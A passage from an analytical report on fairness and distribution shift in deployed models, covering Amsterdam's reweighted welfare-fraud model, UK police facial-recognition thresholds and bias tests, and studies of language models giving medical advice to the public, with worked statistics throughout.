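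The gap on the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, could also be due to chance. The non-Dutch rates fit a group of 345 people with 183 flags, 61 of them wrong (multiples of these numbers would fit too). With 345 people, the 95% interval for the non-Dutch share of 17.68% is about 14% to 22%, and the Dutch share of 13.70% has its own margin of error. The gap in false discovery rates could be due to chance too. The gap in false positive rates is much better supported, because the non-Dutch interval is about 36% to 52%, well above the Dutch rate of 25.86%.

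### What reweighting does

The team knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so they retrained the model with weights on the training cases. A case with a weight of 2 influences training as much as two ordinary cases. Among people worth investigating, the team gave more weight to those of Western nationality and less to those of non-Western nationality. Among people not worth investigating, they did the reverse.

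This matches a standard method that Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe. The weight for a case is

(share of all cases in its group × share of all cases with its label) / (share of all cases with both)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose that 1,000 training cases include 600 people of Western nationality, 45% of them worth investigating, and 400 people of non-Western nationality, 60% of them worth investigating. The method gives these weights:

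| Group and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Each group's total weight in training stays the same, at 600 and 400. But within each group, 51% of the weight is now on people worth investigating, so inferring a person's nationality no longer improves the model's predictions.

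In a simple model that has nationality as an input, this moves everyone's score toward the overall prevalence. In this example, a non-Western applicant's score falls from 0.60 to 0.51, which is below Amsterdam's threshold, and a Western applicant's score rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The smaller group's scores move further because the overall prevalence is closer to the larger group's.

Smart Check did not have nationality as an input, so the weights could only work through inputs correlated with it. If people with many past addresses were more often non-Western, for instance, reweighting would change the points the model gave everybody for having many addresses. A correction for nationality can therefore change the results for groups it was not meant to affect.

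Ionescu and colleagues measured the side effects of reweighting in 3,000 rounds of simulated data. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighting reduced the share of the minority that the model flagged from 12.6% to 11.1%, but raised the share of its true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. In the same setting, a decision tree had almost no gap in missed cases between the groups before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 percentage points the other way afterwards. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every type of model, so checking it alone would not have revealed these effects.

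The simulation concerns health care, where people are harmed when a model misses them, whereas in welfare checks they are harmed when it flags them. Reweighting therefore harms the group with the lower prevalence, which in Amsterdam's data was the Dutch applicants. However, the simulated models had group membership as an input, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may differ without it.

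On the city's test data, reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The team had not tried to correct any other difference. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap in false positive rates grew too.

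The city also compared the model with its caseworkers, which few organizations do. Caseworkers had the opposite bias to the first model, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

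Amsterdam had some warning that such corrections can fall short. In a study carried out at the city and completed in October 2020, a researcher named Goedhart compared several fairness methods. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, Goedhart concludes that the formulas "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

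### The pilot

In 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the run from June to August, while the register gives April to July.

In use, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of the first model's. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

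Accounts differ on how well anyone could check the model's results. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot gives little information about the cases the model missed, because nobody would routinely have investigated the people it did not flag.

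Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. Meuwese and colleagues write that the final decision not to use the model came in early 2024, after an evaluation. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What a score of 0.56 meant

The extra investigations are easy to explain. The model learned from cases of which more than half were worth investigating, so its scores were far too high for ordinary applicants. If prevalence is the only thing that changes, a simple formula corrects a score. Write the score as odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and then

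odds in use = odds from the score × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the training prevalence)

The city sent people to investigators at a score of 0.56, which looked like a better-than-even chance of a problem but may have meant a chance of about 9%. A score of 0.56 is equivalent to odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. The prevalence in the training data was 50%, which is odds of 1. If the prevalence in use was 7%, the overall odds were 0.07/0.93 = 0.075. The corrected odds for a score of 0.56 are then 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, which gives the 9%. For the threshold to mean a 56% chance in use, the city would have had to set it at about 0.94.

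The 7% is the rate at which caseworkers flagged people. Nobody knows the true prevalence. It could be lower, since more than half of investigations found nothing, or higher, since caseworkers surely missed some cases. The city's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. A score of 0.56 would mean a probability of about 4% if the prevalence were 3%, and about 18% if it were 15%.

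Among Dutch applicants, the first model caught about 44% of the people worth investigating and wrongly flagged about 26% of the rest. If 7% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating, the model would flag 27% of all Dutch applicants, almost four times the caseworkers' rate, and only 11% of those flags would be right. The reweighted model's error rates were somewhat different, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the pilot's threshold was too low. Raising it would easily have reduced the number of flags but might have left the bias in place.

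### Why did the bias reverse?

The change in prevalence cannot explain the reversal by nationality. Reweighting had equalized the false positive shares in data where far more of the non-Dutch cases were worth investigating, so non-Dutch applicants still had a false positive rate about 30% higher. Nearly all live applicants have nothing to investigate, so the false positive share and the false positive rate are almost the same among them. A change in prevalence alone would therefore have brought back the old bias, with the model wrongly flagging non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants.

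Each difference, taken alone, could plausibly be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% interval for that excess would run from 2% fewer to 52% more. A 22% excess would be clearly more than chance only if the model wrongly flagged at least a fifth of all applicants. For nationality, if a quarter of the applicants were non-Dutch and the model wrongly flagged a fifth of everyone, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the first model's gap of 4.0 points. Still, Lighthouse Reports found a reversal for most of the groups it examined, which is less likely to be chance, although the groups overlap.

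Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but that can only be part of the explanation. The correction was about right on the test data. It could have been too large for the pilot's applicants if nationality was less closely related to the label among them than among the people in the training data, which is quite possible with selective labels. If caseworkers had sent non-Dutch applicants for investigation only on stronger suspicion, a larger share of the investigated non-Dutch cases would have turned out to be justified, even if non-Dutch applicants overall were no more likely than Dutch ones to have made errors. Caseworkers' lower rate of wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants fits this idea. But the team did not reweight by sex, so overcorrection for nationality could have reversed the difference between men and women only indirectly, through inputs related to both nationality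 and sex.

A change in the applicants could have affected the results for both nationality and sex. The pilot began more than a year after the last of the trial applications, and applicants' circumstances may have changed. A bigger difference is probably that the pilot included everyone who applied. The test data had roughly equal numbers of people worth and not worth investigating, so they can't have been a cross-section of applicants if the caseworkers' figure of 7% is anywhere near the true prevalence. The city had tested the model's fairness on innocent people who had mostly looked suspicious to somebody. Most innocent people in the pilot would never have attracted attention, and the inputs that cause false alarms among them may be common in different groups. This is a change in *p*(*x* | *y*) as well as in prevalence.

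The labels may have changed too. In the trial, staff re-examined old applications knowing that nothing would happen to the applicant, while in the pilot their judgment could start an investigation. A flag counts as a false positive only when an employee clears the applicant. If employees were more willing to clear Dutch applicants and women, those groups would show more false positives even if the model had not changed. The pilot's errors fell on the same two groups as the caseworkers' own errors had, which could reflect how staff judge people or something about ordinary applicants that both the caseworkers and the model got wrong.

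The results of the first model, without reweighting, on the pilot data would help to separate these explanations. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants and women, then the applicants or the labels must have changed. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants and men, reweighting would be the most likely cause. The city gave Lighthouse results for both versions of the model on the training, trial and pilot data, so the comparison is possible in principle. But it would be incomplete, because people whom only the first model would have flagged may never have been properly checked.

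The figures are not fully reproducible. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals. When the city re-ran parts of its own analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse saw no sign that anybody had altered the numbers and considered the results substantively the same. But if the new split put some training cases into the test set, the new figures would overstate the model's performance. This matters most for the claim that reweighting had made the model fair, which rests on small differences between groups.

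Better labels would answer more of these questions than further analysis of the old labels. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects the city's enforcement. Random checks produce labels for people nobody suspected, which removes the selection problem, but the labels still depend on subjective judgment. The checks are also expensive, and 1,000 of them would be too few for a precise comparison of groups. With a prevalence between 3% and 7%, they would find only 30 to 70 people worth investigating.

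### Opponents of any such model

The Participation Council had opposed the project from the start. The city dropped some inputs, including age, in response to its objections, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This argument does not depend on how errors are distributed across groups, so showing that the model was unbiased would not have answered it.

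Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought officials were wrong to believe they could engineer fairness. In a letter, de Zwart warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. The warning was reasonable, although de Zwart did not predict that the model would become biased against Dutch applicants. De Zwart also questions whether a government may use other people's past behavior to judge what a citizen will do, and would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

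Meuwese and colleagues, who all have roles at the Dutch auditing organization Algorithm Audit, take a middle position. They describe an expert committee's advice on a similar model in Rotterdam and think it also applies to Amsterdam. The committee accepted risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and preferred to combine it with manual selection and random samples. Meuwese and colleagues think Amsterdam developed its model more carefully than Rotterdam did, but never made clear why it needed machine learning instead of simpler rules that people could understand.

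Some of the city's team wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, told reporters in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the cancellation harder to defend because it returned applicants to a process with its own biases. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city promised to study those human biases but has postponed the study several times.

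## Police facial recognition in the UK: a measured bias and a threshold decision

Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a pilot, but police in the UK had been using their face-search software for years when tests showed that it wrongly matched some groups far more often than others. Police chiefs raised the decision threshold, which reduced the bias, but they reversed the change a month later because searches were producing too few leads.

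### How a search works

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share intelligence. Its face search, which police call retrospective facial recognition, is used to identify an unknown person after a crime. Live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for wanted people, is a separate system. The *Summary* (2025) of the test results from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes the steps in a search. An investigator obtains a picture of the suspect, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, and a trained operator submits it. Software from the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and returns the most similar ones. The operator reviews them and passes a convincing match to the investigator, who must check it again and look for other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000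 searches a month.

The software gives every comparison a similarity score, and the decision threshold is the score a photograph must reach to appear in the results. Without a threshold, every search returns a list of faces, even if the suspect has never been arrested. A higher threshold removes more chance resemblances, but it also removes the right person if the picture is too poor to score well.

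The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody. Such an error can harm the person returned, not the suspect. That person looks like the suspect and is usually of the same sex and ethnic group. They are in the database because they were arrested, though they may not have been convicted.

### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, which published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL had photographs of 401 volunteers, most from acting and extras agencies and the rest teenage police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, which showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's own custody-style photograph was in the collection for 3,513 searches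 and absent for 3,914.

With no threshold, the software put the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results at five thresholds. "Matches found" is the share of searches with a true match that returned that match, and the other columns are false positive rates.

| Threshold | Matches found | Everyone | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
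| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. The rate was high for Black women, and Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis products, similarly found the most errors among darker-skinned women.

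At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found the right person for 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Raising the threshold therefore replaced a difference between groups in wrong matches with a difference in missed identifications. Wrong matches matter more for fairness because they can bring police attention to people with no connection to the crime.

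The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, have refused to say which threshold police use. But the Home Office wrote in its *Summary* that the software finds over 99% of true matches at that threshold. In NPL's results, the software found that many only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where Black women had a false positive rate of 9.9% or more. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

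### An average that depends on who is searched

NPL's overall rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.8 reflects its choice of volunteers, 42% of whom were white, 28% Black and 24% Asian. If police searched for equal numbers of white, Asian and Black people, the average would be

(0.04% + 4.0% + 5.5%) / 3 = 3.2%

If 80% of the people were white, 10% Asian and 10% Black, it would be

0.8 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 4.0% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%

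A force could truthfully report an average false positive rate of 1% even if one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else. Two forces using identical software can also have different averages because they search for different mixes of people. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 31,078 searches by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023–24 and 3,813 by Police Scotland, which serves a much less diverse population.

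NPL made a related calculation for the people searches wrongly return. It reweighted its results to match the mix of people police arrest, and looked at the top-ranked face in each false match at a threshold of 0.7. The arrest shares below are calculated from the arrest counts NPL used.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
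| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

White men are the largest group among the wrong matches because police arrest so many of them. NPL concluded that the mix of people searched can affect the balance of results more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the totals, but the table still shows the bias. Black women's share of the wrong matches is about nine times their share of arrests, while white men's share is less than half their share of arrests. Asian men get less attention than Black women in public discussion of the test, but with this mix of searches they would receive three times as many wrong matches.

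### Sixty Black women, about 590 searches

The highest error rate, 9.9%, comes from only 60 Black women. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, so these women account for roughly 590 of the searches without a true match. If the searches were independent, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points, but NPL's published figure is 2.6 points.

The searches are not independent because they repeat the same faces. A woman who closely resembles somebody in the database will tend to do so in all ten of her photographs, so she may cause several false matches. NPL's standard error implies that the 590 searches provide about as much information as 130 independent ones, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for Black men or white women.

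The ratio between groups is much less certain than the gap. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, 2025), a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported that Black women had false positives almost 100 times as often as white women at some settings (9.9% compared with 0.1%). But the standard error for white volunteers as a whole was as large as their rate, 0.04%, which is what a single false match would produce. One more false match among white women would double their rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero, so the true ratio could easily be 20 or several hundred.

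The zero error rates at the 0.9 threshold are also uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 130 independent searches for Black women would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

### Clear photographs and a small database

NPL's volunteers posed for their photographs. Some pictures were selfies or had uneven outdoor light, and some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats. But the photographers retook blurred shots, and every face was in focus with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. A CCTV camera may capture a small, blurred face from above, half hidden by a hood. Such a picture will usually lower the right person's score, so the software will find fewer than 99% of true matches at the same threshold. The effect of poor pictures on false matches is harder to predict. NPL warned that image quality can change the scores of both right and wrong matches, and that police may need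 to adjust the threshold.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection. Every extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold, so false matches should be more common in real use than in the test at the same threshold.

However, the extra photographs are not spread evenly across groups. The test collection held about 30,000 photographs of Black women and 30,000 of white women. If the real database has the same mix as arrests, it holds roughly 190,000 photographs of Black women and 2.5 million of white women, so the number of potential lookalikes grows about 6-fold for Black women and 84-fold for white women. If false matches come only from the suspect's own group and each photograph adds the same small chance of one, then at a threshold of 0.8, about half of searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a false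 match, compared with about 8% of such searches for white women.

These figures are crude, and the 8% may depend on a single false match in the test. But they suggest that the test could understate how often false matches happen in use and overstate the ratio between groups. NPL's results are good evidence that this software is biased at some thresholds, but they don't estimate its error rates in police work.

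### The threshold goes up and comes back down

All of these tests came after deployment. Police have had the face search since 2013 or 2014 and the current algorithm since 2021. The Home Office tested the new version in 2022. According to Wilding and Boffey, it returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but false positives were more common in women than in men and performance varied by race.

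The Home Office commissioned NPL's work in winter 2023, alongside plans for a large increase in searches. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that NPL had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, this significantly reduced the bias across race, age and sex. But the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the order the following month.

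The public heard nothing about this for more than a year, while official pressure to use the tool grew. In spring 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The Home Office published NPL's report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In the Bridges case, the court found that South Wales Police had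 breached this duty in its use of live facial recognition.

### How many of the lost matches were right?

The police had a serious reason for the reversal. A potential match may be the only lead in a case, and NPCC documents record forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic" had become of little use. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* gives examples of what a search can achieve. One man admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him, and received a sentence of more than seven years. (The factsheet gives no sign of whether a higher threshold would have missed him.)

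Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, asked in response whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He considers convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and doubts that it would withstand a legal challenge. Wrong matches also take up police time.

A potential match is any face that scores above the threshold, right or wrong, so the fall from 56% to 14% can't settle this dispute. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning anybody. If most of those 42 had returned the right person, the higher threshold made the police miss many suspects. If most had returned the wrong person, it removed false leads that would have wasted police time and put innocent people at risk.

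NPL's figures can't explain such a large fall. Suppose police had been using a threshold of 0.8 and the suspect was in the database in 55% of searches. With the test's error rates, 56% of searches would return somebody at 0.8 and 51% at 0.9. Even if police had started from 0.7, the share would have fallen only to about 32%. Real searches must therefore differ greatly from the test. Either the right person scores much lower in CCTV pictures or many more of the original matches were wrong, and both are likely.

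During the month at the higher threshold, police could have run the same pictures at both settings and recorded which of the lost matches investigators later confirmed with other evidence. They could then have calculated, for each group, how many true leads were lost for every false match avoided. Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC has published such figures, so the public can't judge whether the trade-off was reasonable.

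Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced unequal errors in the ankle-injury study. It would be awkward here because operators would have to classify unknown suspects by sex and ethnicity before searching, often from a poor-quality image.

### Wrong matches and wrongful arrests

A false positive in NPL's test means that the software returned the wrong person as a possible match. Before it can lead to an arrest, an operator and an investigator must both accept the match, and the investigator is supposed to find supporting evidence. The Home Office relies heavily on these checks. It says that they were in place before the test and that police reissued their training and guidance afterwards. NPL tested only the software, so its 9.9% for Black women is the software's false positive rate, not the share whom police wrongly suspect.

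According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database by November 2025. The best-known British complaint about facial recognition concerns live cameras, not database searches. It comes from Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist who is suing the Metropolitan Police. He was not arrested, but says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

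The lack of reported arrests is only weak evidence that the checks work. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match, and someone questioned and released may never learn that a face search was the reason. Wilding and Boffey suggest that thousands of people could have been misidentified in the more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. That is plausible if "misidentified" means that the software returned the wrong face, but there is no evidence for that many if it means that police treated the wrong person as a suspect.

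Several leads on forensics, race and technology for the national association of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces in England and Wales, complained that police had deployed the system without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025). They attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

People may also struggle to correct these errors. The software returns the closest lookalikes among millions of faces, so its wrong matches are the ones people find hardest to reject. A lower threshold gives operators more wrong matches to examine. If operators caught nine in ten wrong matches in every group, far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between groups would stay the same.

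### The 2026 inspection

By the time it published the test, the Home Office had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police forces use these searches. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account of those findings.

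Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action". These findings are the best evidence so far about the human checks, and they contradict the Home Office's assurance that users always look for further evidence. But they don't show how often the checks fail, or whether they fail more often for some ethnic groups. The inspectors warned of a risk of wrongful arrest, but the summary mentions no confirmed case.

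The inspectors also found operators submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which NPL's photographers would have retaken or cropped. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database can be falsely matched.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectors as saying that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. If that percentage is comparable with the NPCC's earlier ones, forces were using a much looser setting than in autumn 2024, when only 14% of searches returned a possible match. CaraComp also reports that police do not always record their searches. Without a record, neither a wrongly suspected person nor an inspector can trace the mistake.

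### A new algorithm and a planned law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. In December 2025 it expected to begin operational tests early in 2026, and a spokesperson said the new software had "no statistically significant bias". Inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests police were still using the old one for at least part of the inspection.

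The *Summary* is worded more carefully than the spokesperson's statement. It describes the new algorithm as one that police *can* use at settings with no significant variation between groups. The old algorithm nearly met that standard. At 0.85, NPL found no statistically significant differences in its false positive rates, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. With only 60 Black women in a test, a real difference can easily be statistically insignificant. The new algorithm will be an improvement if it still finds enough suspects in ordinary CCTV pictures at a setting where false matches are rare in every group. Showing that requires results by group at the threshold police actually choose, on pictures like the ones they submit.

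The law may soon require more checks of this kind. According to the inspectors, no comprehensive statute governs the technology, and forces struggle to understand the legal basis for their searches. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspection findings, sets out the government's plan to legislate. The new law would give police specific powers and duties, and create an independent body able to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

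These are still high-level proposals. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had argued after the 2025 disclosure that meaningful oversight depends on promptly publishing research and telling regulators about known risks of bias. A duty to do so would have mattered in September 2024, when the police chiefs had NPL's findings but the regulator did not.

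## Language models: benchmark scores, languages and real users

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, has a much wider range of users and tasks than police face search, which has one task and a few thousand trained operators. People use the same model to write software, draft a letter to a landlord or ask about a headache, and the developer can't know in advance who they will be or what they will want.

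Comparing *p*, the distribution in training and testing, with *q*, the distribution in use, is much harder for language models. Developers of leading models disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't describe *p*. They also often can't tell whether the questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) were in the training text. If they were, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Each group of users also has its own *q*. The most important subgroups for these models are defined by language, dialect, level of education and kind of request.

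### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

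The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

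Accuracy fell by 60 points for naming conditions and by about 12 points for choosing a course of action, which matters more for a patient's health. Someone who calls an ambulance without knowing the name for bleeding around the brain has still made the right decision. But the chatbots gave no detectable advantage over a search engine, and most people in every group chose the wrong action.

### Where the information was lost

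Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to split the fall in two.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Their failure to mention one in the rest accounts for roughly 26 percentage points of the fall. At least 34 more points came from conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user's final answer left it out.

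Incomplete descriptions explain much of the first loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in seven of those 16 the user added symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for what is missing, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

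The later loss seems to come from how users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Could the mix of users explain the fall?

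A different mix of subgroups can't explain the fall, because both measurements used the same ten scenarios and the same three models. The difference was that a person now relayed the scenario to the model. Random assignment also rules out the chatbot groups having contained less able people than the control group.

A small group of struggling users could not have pulled the average down so far. Even if those users never named a relevant condition and everyone else did as well as the model alone, they would have to make up nearly two thirds of participants to bring the average down to 34.5%.

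Some users may still do much worse than others. The team recorded participants' education, English fluency, internet habits, medical knowledge and experience with language models, and reported its tests of those variables in the supplement. But everyone in the study spoke English and belonged to an online research panel, so the study can't represent people who rarely use a computer or who speak little English. The participants were also acting. Real patients know their own symptoms better than actors do, but they may be frightened or in pain, so results could be better or worse in a real emergency.

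### Two cheaper tests that missed the problem

Developers often measure a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the same models 236 such questions on the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, with scores above 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a scenario's topic while the people using it had a success rate below 20%.

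The team also had another language model play the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

If simulated patients predicted human results perfectly, people would score ten points higher on one scenario than another whenever the simulated patients did, giving a slope of 1. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, each with a margin of error between 0.3 and 0.5. With only ten scenarios per model, a weak relation could easily go unnoticed, but a strong one is very unlikely.

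### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now several generations old. Better medical knowledge alone can't help much, since the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to ask for missing symptoms and give advice that people can act on. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether gains on benchmarks would carry over to real users.

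*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested how well doctors in specialist training and language models question a simulated patient, with up to 20 turns for each of 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%. The doctors also needed fewer turns, about seven compared with twelve. With 60 cases, the true difference in accuracy could be anywhere from about 5 to 38 percentage points. The result still suggests that the models are weaker at asking questions, the part of the job where the Oxford study found its first loss.

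*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin only after someone has done the hard part of turning a patient's vague complaint into a clear description. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone for 66 of 80 new patients. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, in which the chatbot recommended being seen within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the emergencies that should have gone straight to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds of the advice shifting were 11.7 times higher (interval 3.7 to 36.6) when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and the shifts were mostly toward less urgent care.

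*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to the ChatGPT Health result. It tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant, on 17 scenarios, written both as structured case notes and as a patient would write them. It attributes part of the measured failure to the test's setup, which is a fair reason for caution about the "more than half" figure. But ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region, so they tested general models instead of the product.

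None of these studies tested a 2026 model the way the Oxford team tested earlier ones, by giving it to members of the public and comparing them with a control group. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. Finding out would require repeating the experiment, which would not be especially expensive, since the original paid participants £2.25 each.

### What a translated exam leaves out

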